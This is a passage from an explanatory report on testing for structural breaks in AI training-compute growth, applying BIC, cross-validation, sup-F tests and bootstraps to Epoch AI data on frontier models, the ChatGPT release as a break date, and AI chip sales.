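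BIC = n × ln(S / n) + k × ln(n)

Here n is the number of models, S is the sum of their squared distances from the line, and k is the number of parameters. Lower scores are better. With 100 models, each parameter adds 4.6 points to the score, so a kink with two extra parameters must reduce S by about 9% to keep the score from rising. Lohn treats a difference of less than 2 points as insignificant, 2 to 5 as weak evidence and 5 to 10 as strong.

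Epoch AI also used cross-validation. It fitted the line to nine tenths of the models, measured the line's error on the tenth left out, and repeated this for each tenth. A bend that only follows noise should predict the models left out no better than a straight line does.

Epoch AI also ran a bootstrap. It drew 1,000 new samples from its data, with some models appearing more than once and others not at all, and repeated the whole search on each. If the kink fits best in nearly every resample, the result doesn't depend on a few models. But the share of resamples in which it fits best is not the probability that a break occurred. Any flaws in the original data carry over to every resample, and bending towards repeated models can improve the kink's fit.

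### Why a searched date needs a stricter test

The standard test for a break at a known date is the Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow:

F = [(S₁ − S₂) / q] / [S₂ / (n − k)]

S₁ is the squared error of the single line, S₂ is the squared error with the break, q is the number of coefficients that can change, and k is the number of coefficients in the model with the break. A large F means the break reduces the error by more than chance would usually explain.

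If an analyst tries 50 break dates and reports the largest F, a high value is more likely to arise by chance, so the usual threshold is too low. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) gives thresholds for this largest-F test, also called the sup-F or QLR test. The usual thresholds don't apply because a break date has no meaning if there is no break. The table below uses the corrected values that Andrews (2003) published under the same title, converted to the F scale. If growth is steady, the largest F should exceed each value 5% of the time.

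| Dates searched | One coefficient can change | Two can change | Three can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One date, fixed in advance | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Middle 40% of the series | 7.5 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| Middle 70% | 8.7 | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| Middle 90% | 9.7 | 6.4 | 5.1 |

*Nonstationarity II*, a chapter of an online econometrics textbook, applies the test to a model that predicts US economic growth from interest rates. The largest F in the middle 70% of the data is 6.65, at the end of 1980. That exceeds both the 5% threshold of 4.7 and the stricter 1% threshold of 6.0, which is evidence of a change. According to the chapter, a gradual drift can also produce a significant result, so this result doesn't show that the change was sudden.

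These thresholds are only a rough guide for compute data, because they apply when the explanatory variables have no trend, and in a growth estimate the explanatory variable is time. Vogelsang (1997), in *Wald-Type Tests for Detecting Breaks in the Trend Function*, extended the tests to trending series. For short or strongly correlated series, Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, suggest a bootstrap as one way to correct the thresholds. The analyst simulates many series that have no break, searches each one in the same way as the real series, and records how often the largest F is at least as high as the one from the real data.

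*Searching for a Break in GNP* (Christiano, 1988) showed how much this can matter. Several economists had argued that the trend in US output broke after the Second World War, for example with the oil shock of 1973. Christiano tested nearly every quarter from 1948 to 1987 and got the largest F statistic, 6.14, at the start of 1950. The textbook threshold for a date fixed in advance was 3.1, so the break looked highly significant.

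He then simulated 1,000 series with a steady trend and no break. The correct 5% threshold was 5.5 for a fixed date in the middle of the sample and 10.2 for a date chosen by searching. The largest F was at least 6.14 in more than 40% of the series. An analyst who searched for the best date and then used the textbook threshold would have found a "significant" break in 98% of them.

Christiano also warns about break dates that seem to come from outside the data. A researcher who chooses 1973 because of the oil shock may also have seen a chart that bends there or heard from a colleague who had searched the whole decade. If growth had been steady, the probability of a result at least as strong as the one for 1973 was about 5% by the textbook method. It was 40–60% if the researcher had searched 1973 to 1978, and 60–75% if the search had covered the whole 1970s. Using the release of ChatGPT as a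 break date raises the same problem.

A recent AI example shows both problems on a small scale. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently AI models use computing power when they design machine-learning experiments, relative to human experts. The paper tested for a break in the trend across 17 models at each release date with at least three models on either side. The F-statistic peaked at 26.5 on 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Fewer than one in 1,000 simulated series without a break reached that value.

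Jaffe and Sherburn's second measure, which scores only the final result, peaked on the same date with an F of 7.2. They kept a single trend because a peak that high appeared in 12% of their simulations of steady growth. A Chow test at a fixed date would give the same F a p-value of about 0.008, and 7.2 also passes the threshold of 5.9 in the table.

Searching for the break date also makes the growth rate after the break less certain. On the first measure, efficiency doubled every 3.0 months after the break, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 4.8 months when the date was fixed. Repeating the search in each resample widened the interval to 1.7 to 5.0 months, which raised the upper limit on growth from about 37x to 133x per year. The original date was the best one in only 48% of resamples.

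### Epoch AI's results

Epoch AI ran its search on the running top 10, with and without the programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and on all notable models. A negative BIC difference means the bent or broken line did better than the straight one.

| Models counted | Shape | BIC difference | Share of resamples won | Best break date | Later growth per year (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
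| Running top 10 | Kink | −37.9 | 100% | January 2018 | 3.3x (2.8x to 4.1x) |
| Running top 10 | Discontinuity | −44.2 | 100% | June 2018 | 4.4x (3.7x to 5.3x) |
| Top 10 without the two AlphaGo programs | Kink | −20.9 | 100% | January 2018 | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) |
| Top 10 without the two AlphaGo programs | Discontinuity | −19.2 | 100% | August 2018 | 4.8x (3.8x to 6.0x) |
| All notable models | Kink | +6.2 | 42% | December 2018 | 5.55x (3.9x to over 100,000x) |
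| All notable models | Discontinuity | +9.5 | 46% | December 2018 | 4.6x (2.4x to over 160 million x) |

A single straight line fits the top 10 poorly. Epoch AI repeated the comparison for cutoffs from the top 5 to the top 20, and a line with a discontinuity performed best in every resample at every cutoff. A hyperbolic model performed far worse than the straight line, as expected for a series that slowed down.

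The date is much less certain than the slowdown. Without the AlphaGo programs, the interval for the kink runs from October 2016 to August 2019 (Epoch AI labels it 80% in the text and 90% in the table). The interval for a discontinuity runs from September 2014 to June 2020. "Around 2018" is a fair description, but the data give no specific support for January 2018.

Cross-validation supports the kink more weakly than BIC does. The published scores and p-values imply that the top 10 without AlphaGo contained about 96 models. With that many models, a BIC gain of 20.9 should mean the kink cuts the squared error by more than a quarter. In cross-validation, the kink cut the error by only 4%, from 0.53 to 0.51, and the discontinuity raised it to 0.54.

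A possible explanation is that the fit also let the scatter of the models differ before and after the break. Judging from the scores, Epoch AI counted three extra parameters for the kink, although a new slope and a break date account for only two. If the third was a second measure of scatter, some of the BIC gain came from a change in scatter rather than in growth. Casini and Perron point out that an unmodeled change in scatter can distort a test for a change in slope.

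For Google DeepMind's top models, a kink in January 2018 improved BIC by 26 points and was preferred in every resample, but Epoch AI kept the straight line because the cross-validation error rose from 1.37 to 1.42. The kink in the top 10 passes the same cross-validation test, but only narrowly when the AlphaGo programs are excluded.

### Why notable models give a different answer

For all notable models, BIC favors a straight line over a kinked one by 6.2 points, the cross-validation error is 3.27 with or without the kink, and fewer than half of the resamples favor the kink. A simple test gives the kink a p-value of about 0.01, but it ignores the search for the break date. An analyst who relied on that test alone could report that compute growth sped up to 5.55x per year in December 2018.

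The p-value is less convincing after accounting for the search for the break date. The test statistic is about 11.2. If only the slope changes at the break, this exceeds the threshold of 8.7 for a search of the middle 70% of the series. If the scatter changes too, the statistic is 5.6 per parameter, just below the threshold of 5.9.

The BIC result isn't decisive either. If Epoch AI had counted two extra parameters for the same fit instead of three, the straight line's lead would have shrunk from 6.2 points to about 0.4, nearly a tie. A heavier penalty is defensible, because searching for the break date adds more flexibility than an ordinary parameter does. But the data are too noisy to rule out a speed-up, as Epoch AI concluded.

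The upper limit on later growth is very high because some resamples put the best break date near the end of the series. The date was as late as October 2023 in some cases, which left only seven months of data. Notable models scatter by about 1.8 orders of magnitude around their trend. With ten models spread evenly over seven months, the standard error of the slope is about three orders of magnitude per year, or a factor of roughly 1,000. The ten-model minimum prevents the worst cases, but ten models released close together still give a very imprecise estimate of an annual rate.

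Growth can slow in the top 10 series and speed up among notable models without contradiction. Up to June 2020, the top 10 grew 6.9x per year and notable models 3.2x, so the gap between the largest models and the rest was widening. The best-fitting rates after 2018 are 4.2x for the top 10 and 5.55x for notable models. Together, these changes would mean that the gap stopped widening and perhaps began to close.

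The evidence for the slowdown is much stronger than the evidence for the speed-up. Both could be exaggerated by gaps in the data: the notable series is missing small models from its latest years, which could exaggerate the speed-up, and the top 10 has too few early models, which could exaggerate the slowdown.

### Keeping or dropping AlphaGo

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are outliers close to the 2018 break, so they make the earlier line steeper and the later one flatter. Epoch AI left them out of its main result, so it reports growth of 4.2x per year since 2018 instead of 3.3x. Over five years, compute would grow three times as much at the higher rate.

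Epoch AI's reason was that the two programs were unusual, because most of their compute went into simulated games. AlphaGo Zero's compute estimate was also revised down by a large amount, which is another reason not to let it determine a trend.

But the two programs were actual projects that ran on real hardware, so a series meant to track the largest training runs should normally include them. Epoch AI also excluded only these two, although OpenAI Five and DeepMind's AlphaStar learned by playing simulated games as well. Excluding compute used to generate data is also harder to justify now, because it would leave out part of the training of many reasoning models.

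An analyst can avoid most of this dispute by allowing a jump between the two trend lines. With AlphaGo included, the discontinuity model scores 6.3 BIC points better than the kink model and gives later growth of 4.4x per year, close to the 4.2x from the kink model without AlphaGo. The lower estimate of 3.3x appears only if the analyst keeps the outliers and requires the lines to meet.

A later model, Grok 4, also suggests that 3.3x a year is too low. It was released in July 2025 and used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Projecting from GPT-3 to that month at 3.3x a year gives about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, compared with 4.6 × 10²⁶ for the kink without AlphaGo and 5.7 × 10²⁶ for the discontinuity with AlphaGo. Although this checks only one model, and GPT-3 was itself part of the data behind all three rates, the 3.3x projection is too low by a factor of more than three.

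### A kink, or an earlier jump?

Lohn had already found a slowdown in 2023 among models within a factor of ten of the compute record. A kinked line fit the data better than a straight one by 32 BIC points. Using a related measure, the Akaike Information Criterion, he estimated a one in 50 million chance that the straight line was better.

That figure comes from comparing only two shapes and treating every compute estimate as correct. His data also came from Epoch AI's database, so his result and the top-10 result are based on much the same models and don't independently confirm each other.

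The results differ for record-setting models. Sevilla and colleagues found that the compute record grew 3.2x per year from 2009 to 2016, doubling every 7.2 months. For 2016 to 2022, their regressions give 2.7x per year with the two AlphaGo programs and 3.0x without them. Both slowdowns are small given that each estimate rests on seven to nine models. The 3.0x figure is also doubtful, because the central estimate of its doubling time, 7.5 months, falls outside the published interval of 6.1 to 7.1 months.

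The record series has a noticeable jump, which Sevilla and colleagues date to around September 2015. The fitted line for the earlier period ends at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The line for the later period starts at least 300 times higher, at 10²¹ FLOP without AlphaGo or 4 × 10²¹ with it.

A jump in compute in 2015 could produce a kink in the fitted trend in 2018 even if the growth rate never changed. Suppose that models are spread evenly from January 2010 to May 2024 and that compute grows 4.2x per year throughout, except for a 100-fold jump in October 2015. A least-squares fit that allows a kink but no jump puts the kink in August 2018, with growth of about 8.5x per year before it and 4.2x after. The fitted line is steeper before the kink because it has to make up for the jump.

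Epoch AI's discontinuity fit is the right check because it could have placed a jump in 2015, but it put the jump in mid-2018, with or without AlphaGo. Without AlphaGo, however, the interval for the date includes 2015, and the kink model scores only 1.7 points better than the discontinuity model, which is insignificant on Lohn's scale. Casini and Perron also explain that if a trend has more than one break, a search for a single break may settle on a date that matches none of them. A jump in 2015 followed by a milder slowdown a few years later is therefore still possible.

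### What could have slowed growth

Epoch AI suggests that the break came from a "compute overhang", meaning that before 2018 researchers were training models that were small relative to the hardware they could get. Once they saw that larger models worked better, they could expand quickly by adding GPUs. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to build. Epoch AI said it was not confident in this explanation.

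The number of chips per training run fits the explanation well. It grew about 3.3x per year from AlexNet's two GPUs to the 800 that one project used in 2017, compared with 1.69x per year among frontier models since 2018. The earlier rate is rough because it is based on only two projects, but the difference is large enough to account for a slowdown from about 7x to 4x per year.

Sevilla and colleagues had listed several possible causes for the slower growth they saw among large-scale models between 2016 and 2022. Besides the chip shortage, they suggested that splitting a model across many processors was hard and needed specialist engineering teams. Epoch AI gives a similar explanation. They also mentioned limited budgets and the possibility that companies had trained larger models without publishing them, in which case part of the slowdown would come from missing data.

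Lohn put more weight on cost. He estimated that raising a model's training budget from $10 million to $100 million increased its success rate on a set of programming problems from about 64% to 74%. He thought such diminishing returns were already making companies reluctant to spend more.

If rising costs caused the slowdown, growth should have kept slowing as training runs became more expensive. If developers had instead used up the spare hardware, growth should have dropped once and then continued as fast as they could build clusters. The record's steady 4.2x annual growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4 fits the hardware explanation better.

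## Judging whether growth changed after ChatGPT

After ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, the public noticed AI, companies raised their budgets, and chip sales surged in 2023. Analysts who split a series of training compute at the release date choose it because it is famous, and they have probably already seen a chart that bends near it. Christiano's warning about testing for a break at the 1973 oil shock therefore applies here too.

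The timing is also a problem, because a model enters the data on its release date, long after its developer secured the chips. GPT-4 came out 15 weeks after ChatGPT. OpenAI trained it on a Microsoft cluster of 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, and Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year. A new data center usually takes one to two years. OpenAI must therefore have planned GPT-4's training run before it knew how popular ChatGPT would be.

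Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, released in December 2023, is a more plausible response to ChatGPT. Epoch AI checked whether Google's scaling sped up with this model and found no decisive evidence that it did. Grok 3, released in February 2025, is a clearer case because xAI first had to build the Colossus data center, which opened in August 2024 and had more than 100,000 H100 chips. If ChatGPT changed the growth of training compute, the effect should have appeared gradually between late 2023 and 2025, not in November 2022.

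### When the later segment is short

Epoch AI's estimate that the compute of notable models grew 4.4x per year from February 2022 to May 2024 is too imprecise to show a change. Its interval runs from 1.5x to 11.8x, so growth could have been well below or well above the long-run rate of 4.1x per year. The period also starts nine months before ChatGPT's release, because Epoch AI was measuring growth since its previous update.

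For notable language models released since June 2017, Epoch AI fitted a line with a jump and searched for the best date for the jump. The best fit put it in November 2022, followed by growth of 71x per year. On its own, this looks like strong evidence that ChatGPT had an effect.

The other results weaken the case for a speed-up. The 90% interval for the 71x estimate runs from 3.9x to 9,773x. The line with a jump scores 12 BIC points worse than a single straight line, predicts left-out models less well and does better in only 35% of resamples. The interval for the break date runs from January 2018 to November 2023. If the line can bend but not jump, the best-fitting break date moves to September 2019 and later growth is 6.5x per year, slower than the 9.5x for the whole period. The same data can therefore show a large speed-up or a slowdown, depending on whether the analyst lets the line jump.

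The 71x is so uncertain because it describes only 18 months. For models spread evenly over a segment, the standard error of the slope is roughly:

standard error ≈ 3.5 × s / (L × √n)

Here s is the scatter of the models around the line in orders of magnitude (OOM), L is the length of the segment in years, and n is the number of models. If developers release models at a steady rate, halving the segment also halves n, so the standard error rises by a factor of 2.8.

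Epoch AI's table of notable models allows the same exercise with later data. It has 63 language models from November 2022 to May 2024, including multimodal ones, and they scatter by about 1.5 OOM. A straight line fitted to them rises 44x per year, with a standard error of about 0.42 OOM per year. This gives a 90% interval of roughly 9x to 220x per year, even with the start date fixed. Small changes to the sample change the estimated rate substantially.

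| Language models included | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| November 2022 to May 2024 | 44x |
| The same period without Mogrifier RLSTM | 18x |
| December 2022 to May 2024 | 20x |
| November 2022 to September 2025 | 11x |
| November 2022 to September 2025 without Mogrifier RLSTM | 8x |

Mogrifier RLSTM is a tiny model from 3 November 2022, so it lowers the start of the trend line and makes the slope steeper. Leaving out this one model cuts the estimated growth rate by more than half.

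Adding another 16 months of data has a similar effect, lowering the rate to 11x per year, close to the 9.5x that Epoch AI found for 2017 to 2024. Small models added to the data later would probably lower it further. The speed-up that the search found in 2024 has mostly disappeared as the segment has grown longer.

### The largest run, step by step

Many arguments about whether growth sped up use only a few famous models, each the largest of its time or close to it. The data behind the rates below come from the same table, except for the older estimate of AlphaGo Zero's compute.

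| Step | Increase in compute | Time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3, older estimate | 1.5x | 31 months | 1.2x |
| AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3, current estimate | about 480x | 31 months | 11x |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 68x | 34 months | 4.5x |
| GPT-4 to Grok 4 | 24x | 28 months | 3.9x |

With the older estimate, which Lyzhov used, splitting the series at GPT-3 shows growth rising from 1.2x to 4.5x per year, a large speed-up two and a half years before ChatGPT. With the current estimate, the same split shows a large slowdown.

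On current figures, AlphaGo Zero never held the record for the largest training run, so neither comparison is a good measure of growth in the largest run. When AlphaGo Zero came out in October 2017, the record was 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, set a year earlier by GNMT, Google's translation system. From October 2017 to GPT-3, the record grew 4.4x per year, almost the same rate as from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

The apparent speed-up after ChatGPT depends on the exact break date. When ChatGPT was released, the record holder was Google's Minerva, not the model behind ChatGPT. The record grew 2.4x per year from GPT-3 to ChatGPT's release and 7.4x per year from then until Grok 4, so the annual growth factor appears to have tripled. Splitting the series 15 weeks later, at GPT-4's release, gives rates of 4.5x and 3.9x, with no speed-up.

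The result reverses because GPT-4 used almost eight times as much compute as Minerva, and the choice of break date determines which period includes that jump. It belongs in the earlier period because OpenAI planned GPT-4 before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT could not have caused that training run.

Averaging the largest models reduces this problem. The next table compares the record with the geometric mean (the average on a logarithmic scale) of the five largest models at each date. Both series run from GPT-3's release to Grok 4's.

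| Series | Split | Growth before | Growth after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | ChatGPT | 2.4x | 7.4x |
| Largest model | GPT-4 | 4.5x | 3.9x |
| Five largest models | ChatGPT | 3.7x | 4.9x |
| Five largest models | GPT-4 | 3.8x | 4.9x |

The average of the top five shows a modest rise in growth after ChatGPT, and it barely depends on which of the two dates the analyst chooses. But the size of the rise depends on other choices. Four of the five largest models in November 2022 were versions of Google's PaLM, and counting them as one makes the rise larger, from 3.1x before ChatGPT to 5.8x after. Starting the earlier period in late November 2020 instead of at GPT-3's release raises its growth rate from 3.7x to 4.7x, which nearly eliminates the rise.

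Disputed compute figures change the estimated growth rate about as much. Epoch AI's separate list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP gives GPT-4.5 less than a third of the compute shown in the main table. Using the lower figure reduces the later top-five rate from 4.9x to 4.4x. The list also has a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which is missing from the table. Adding that model raises the rate to 5.3x.

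In the series of single models, an error in the compute estimate for GPT-4 could make growth appear to speed up or slow down, because GPT-4 ends one step and begins the next. If GPT-4 used three times as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, growth was 6.7x per year before it and 2.4x after. If it used a third as much, growth was 3.0x before and 6.3x after. Epoch AI labels its GPT-4 estimate "Speculative", so an error of this size is quite possible.

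The choice of end date can also distort the estimate. In January 2025, Gemini 1.0 Ultra still held the record for training compute, and growth since GPT-4 was only 1.6x per year. Three weeks into February, after xAI released Grok 3, growth since GPT-4 was 4.3x per year.

The series may need another entry by late 2026. Epoch AI's summary of its main findings still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra would roughly double that record. It would also lower estimated growth since GPT-4 to about 3x per year, because more than a year passed between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra. An undisclosed larger run would raise the estimate again.

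### The current estimate

According to Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard, the training compute of the top five language models has grown 5x per year since 2020 (90% interval 4x to 6x), a total increase of about 10,000x. A 10,000x increase takes 5.7 years at that rate, so the fitted line seems to cover growth up to about late 2025, with little information on 2026.

The 5x estimate is the best single figure for the recent growth of the largest language models, but it doesn't show whether growth changed after ChatGPT. Its interval describes the slope of one straight line through the whole period. If growth had been 4x per year in the first half and 6.2x in the second, the average would still be 5x. To test for a change, an analyst has to fit a line whose slope can change and compare it with the straight one.

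### A claim of 44x per year

Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 2026* (2026), a news brief on a technology vendor's website, reports a much larger speed-up, with median frontier training compute growing about 44x per year from 2023 to 2026, compared with 3.8x from 2010 to 2022. It credits the figures to Epoch AI but says no working link to the source was available. Epoch AI's own dashboard gives 5x.

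The claim fails several simple checks:

- **The largest run.** Growth of 44x per year from GPT-4 would have produced a model of about 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP by July 2025. Grok 4 came out that month with about 270 times less.
- **The median.** The brief refers to the median, so the largest run might be the wrong comparison. Among language models in Epoch AI's table, the median rose from 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP in 2023 to 4.1 × 10²⁴ in 2025, an increase of about 16x. Two years at 44x per year would have raised it more than 1,900x.
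- **The total increase.** Three years at 44x per year multiply compute by about 85,000. Epoch AI found an increase of about 10,000x over a period almost twice as long.

The brief's wording is inconsistent too. One sentence says compute grew 44 times *faster* than before 2023, which would mean growth of about 167x per year. The brief also reports that the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP rose from 12 to more than 30 within two weeks in spring 2026, although Epoch AI had already identified more than 30 by June 2025.

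The source of the 44x figure is unclear. It could come from a fit to a short period, since the line through language models from November 2022 to May 2024 rises at the same rate, but the match may be a coincidence. Extending the line to September 2025 lowers the rate to 11x.

### Longer training runs

Part of the growth in compute since 2020 came from running chips for longer. Epoch AI found that training time for the top five language models has grown 1.4x per year (90% interval 1.3x to 1.5x, based on 38 models). On a logarithmic scale, that accounts for about a fifth of compute growth at 5x per year. Among the ten largest models of any kind since 2018, training time grew 1.53x per year, and Epoch AI attributed about a third of compute growth to it.

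Training time can't keep growing at this pace, because a developer that starts a very long run commits early to chips and methods that soon become outdated. Suppose a developer wants to release a model on a fixed date. It can start early and train for longer, or start later with better hardware and algorithms. The value of the run is then proportional to:

L × e^(−g × L)

Here L is the length of the run in years and g is the continuous rate at which hardware and algorithms improve. The first factor rises as the run gets longer, while the second falls because the developer has to start earlier. The product is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3x per year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.35x, for a combined 4.05x per year. This gives g = ln(4.05) = 1.4, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

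On current trends, frontier runs will reach that length in about May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029. If training time then stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in compute would fall from 5x to about 3.6x per year. Developers could avoid the slowdown by adding chips faster or spreading a run over several data centers. Epoch AI also thinks developers can add new chips partway through a run.

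This would be a better break date to test than ChatGPT's release because it comes from a specific mechanism and analysts can write it down before they see the data. If growth slows, they can also check whether training time flattened at the same time.

### Reasons to expect a slowdown or a speed-up

Construction times are another reason to expect slower growth. Epoch AI argues that investors won't pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, because the returns are too uncertain. They are more likely to fund perhaps a tenfold increase and see how much money the models make before deciding on the next. Each step takes longer than the one before. A developer can rent $30 million worth of chips almost immediately, but a $3 billion data center takes one to two years, and a $300 billion expansion could require new chip factories that take four to five years.

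Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a model and releasing it. It estimated that OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2x per year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030. Longer lead times would delay it until about 2035, which implies average growth of about 1.5x per year.

The size of the effect is uncertain. xAI built Colossus in 122 days, far faster than usual, and Epoch AI considers it plausible that each tenfold increase adds much less than a year. Better ways to predict a model's commercial value could also let investors commit before they see sales.

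So far, spending has not slowed in the way this argument predicts. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4x per year and OpenAI's 3x, both faster than the 2.2x in the earlier projection. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But developers can spend this money on serving users or on experiments, so these figures don't show that their final training runs are growing at the same rate.

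The size of the largest data center limits a single training run more directly. The record capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3x per year. With training time also growing 1.4x per year, the compute used in a run that takes up the whole site could grow about 4.6x per year, close to the current trend. Once runs stop getting longer, developers will need to combine several sites or build faster to maintain growth of 5x per year.

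Developers can also give training a larger share of the compute they already have. Epoch AI estimated that this could sustain 5x growth for another one to two years even if total compute grew more slowly. Final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024, so training compute could temporarily grow faster if developers decide that larger runs are worth it.

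Leading AI developers can also take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers together probably used less than half. Their compute can therefore grow faster than the total supply for some time. But if one company started at 12.5%, the middle of OpenAI's range, three doublings would bring its share to 100%. With five companies competing for the same chips, they would reach the limit much sooner.

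## Applying the same checks to chips and spending

Using data from January 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 3.3x per year since 2022, doubling every seven months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, gave a rate of 2.5x per year since 2024. Much of the difference comes from the start dates, because chip sales grew about 6x in 2023 and only the older figure includes that year. Comparing the two rates directly would therefore overstate any slowdown during 2026.

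Analysts of chips and spending also have to decide whether to measure a total or the additions to it, and which companies and costs to include.

### Stock and flow

The stock of AI chips is everything accumulated to date, and the flow is what chip makers sell in a given period. A simple formula connects them:

stock at year end = stock at the start + chips sold − chips retired

If sales grow by the same factor every year, the stock eventually grows by that factor too. When sales growth changes, the stock's growth rate changes more slowly. Suppose the world starts with one unit of computing capacity, no chips are retired, and sales surge in the second year.

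| Year | Units sold | Growth in sales | Stock at year end | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | 2 | 2x |
| 2 | 6 | 6x | 8 | 4x |
| 3 | 15 | 2.5x | 23 | 2.9x |
| 4 | 30 | 2x | 53 | 2.3x |

Sales growth falls from 6x to 2.5x in the third year, but the stock still grows 2.9x. Even if sales stopped growing in year 5, selling another 30 units would raise the stock by 57%.

Both of Epoch AI's figures measure the flow. Epoch AI fitted the older one to the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, although it was described as "total available computing capacity", which sounds like a stock. Adding up the same quarterly estimates gives the stock. The table below shows capacity in millions of H100-equivalents and uses Epoch AI's later estimate of 20.2 million for the 2025 total.

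| Year | Sold in the year | Growth | Total sold since the start of 2022 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.28 | | 0.28 | |
| 2023 | 1.29 | 4.6x | 1.57 | 5.6x |
| 2024 | 5.31 | 4.1x | 6.88 | 4.4x |
| 2025 | 13.3 | 2.5x | 20.2 | 2.9x |

In 2025 the stock grew faster than sales, as in the example. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the stock's growth had slowed to 2.6x in the year to mid-2026, which is close to the current growth in sales.

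The early growth rates for the chip stock are unreliable because the count starts at zero in 2022, leaving out older chips. If the world already had 0.3 million H100-equivalents then, the stock grew 3.2x in 2023 instead of 5.6x. The same addition would barely change the 2025 growth rate.

Annual totals also make the surge look longer than it was. Sales in the last quarter of 2023 were 5.9 times those of a year earlier, which matches Epoch AI's figure of about 6x. The annual total grew only 4.6x in 2023 and 4.1x in 2024, because weak sales in early 2023 held down that year's total. An analyst with annual data would place the main slowdown in 2025, a year later than an analyst with quarterly data would.

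### How one year's surge affects the trend

Nvidia's H100 chip launched in late 2022, and sales rose steeply through 2023. In Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's data center revenue also rose steeply, from $15.0 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2023 to $47.5 billion a year later (3.2x) and $115.3 billion the year after that (2.4x). The revenue figures don't independently confirm the rise in chip sales, because Epoch AI uses Nvidia's revenue to estimate how many chips Nvidia sold.

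A trend line that starts in 2022 averages a slow year, a surge in 2023 and more moderate growth afterward. From the second to the fourth quarter of 2022, sales grew at a rate of only 1.6x per year. A line that starts in 2024 begins at the high level sales had reached after the surge, so the surge doesn't make it steeper.

The next table shows straight lines fitted to Epoch AI's quarterly estimates. All the lines end in the third quarter of 2025, so only the start date differs within each column.

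| First quarter of the series | All manufacturers in the data | Nvidia and Google only |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2022 | 3.9x | 3.5x |
| Q1 2023 | 3.8x | 3.4x |
| Q1 2024 | 2.7x | 2.9x |

Moving the start from 2023 to 2024 lowers the growth rate for all manufacturers from 3.8x to 2.7x per year, even though the last seven quarters of data are the same. Epoch AI's newer figure is 2.5x, so the data added during 2026 changed the result much less than the new start date did.

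The rate since 2022 is higher here than the 3.3x that Epoch AI published, probably because of the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI flagged that quarter as incomplete because its figures for Nvidia and Google stopped at about the end of October. Recorded sales for the quarter were 1.5 million H100-equivalents, but the later total for 2025 implies about 3.7 million. Treating the partial quarter as a full one lowers the fitted rate from 3.9x to 3.4x, while using the implied 3.7 million gives 3.7x. An unfinished final period can make growth appear to slow, and the simplest remedy is to leave it out.

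Changes in coverage also matter. Epoch AI's data for Nvidia begin in early 2022 and for Google in late 2022, but the data for AMD, Huawei and Amazon begin only in 2024. Epoch AI expected these late additions to have little effect because they made up less than 10% of production at the start of 2024. In its quarterly estimates, however, they account for 25% of the computing power sold in the first quarter of 2024, and Amazon accounts for more than half of that share.

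Adding three manufacturers at the start of 2024 makes sales jump at that date, which raises the growth rate since 2022 and makes the later slowdown look larger. With all manufacturers included, the growth rate is 3.9x since 2022 and 2.7x since 2024. With only Nvidia and Google, it is 3.5x since 2022 and 2.9x since 2024. The other three companies also sold some chips before 2024, so the true rate since 2022 is probably between 3.5x and 3.9x.

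The evidence for a further slowdown since 2024 is weak. Epoch AI found signs of one but no statistically significant change, and suggested that the market could be in a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter ending in July 2026. A single supplier can also change the total quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power of its shipments in one quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. By comparison, all manufacturers together sold 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025.

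### Chips sold, chips running and what they can do

Customers take time to install the chips they buy. Of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million would have been running if installation took one quarter, and about 12 million if it took two, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

The delay affects the growth rate as well as the level. In 2025 the stock of chips sold grew 2.9x. The stock of running chips grew 3.3x with a delay of one quarter and 3.5x with a delay of two, because it still reflected the faster sales growth of earlier quarters. If sales growth picked up again, the delay would make the stock of running chips grow more slowly than the stock of chips sold.

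Chip retirements have less effect for now. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, partly because hardware usually lasts several years. Even if every chip sold in 2022 and 2023 had been scrapped by the end of 2025, the stock would have been only 8% smaller. Retirements will matter more if sales growth slows, because old chips will make up a larger share of the total.

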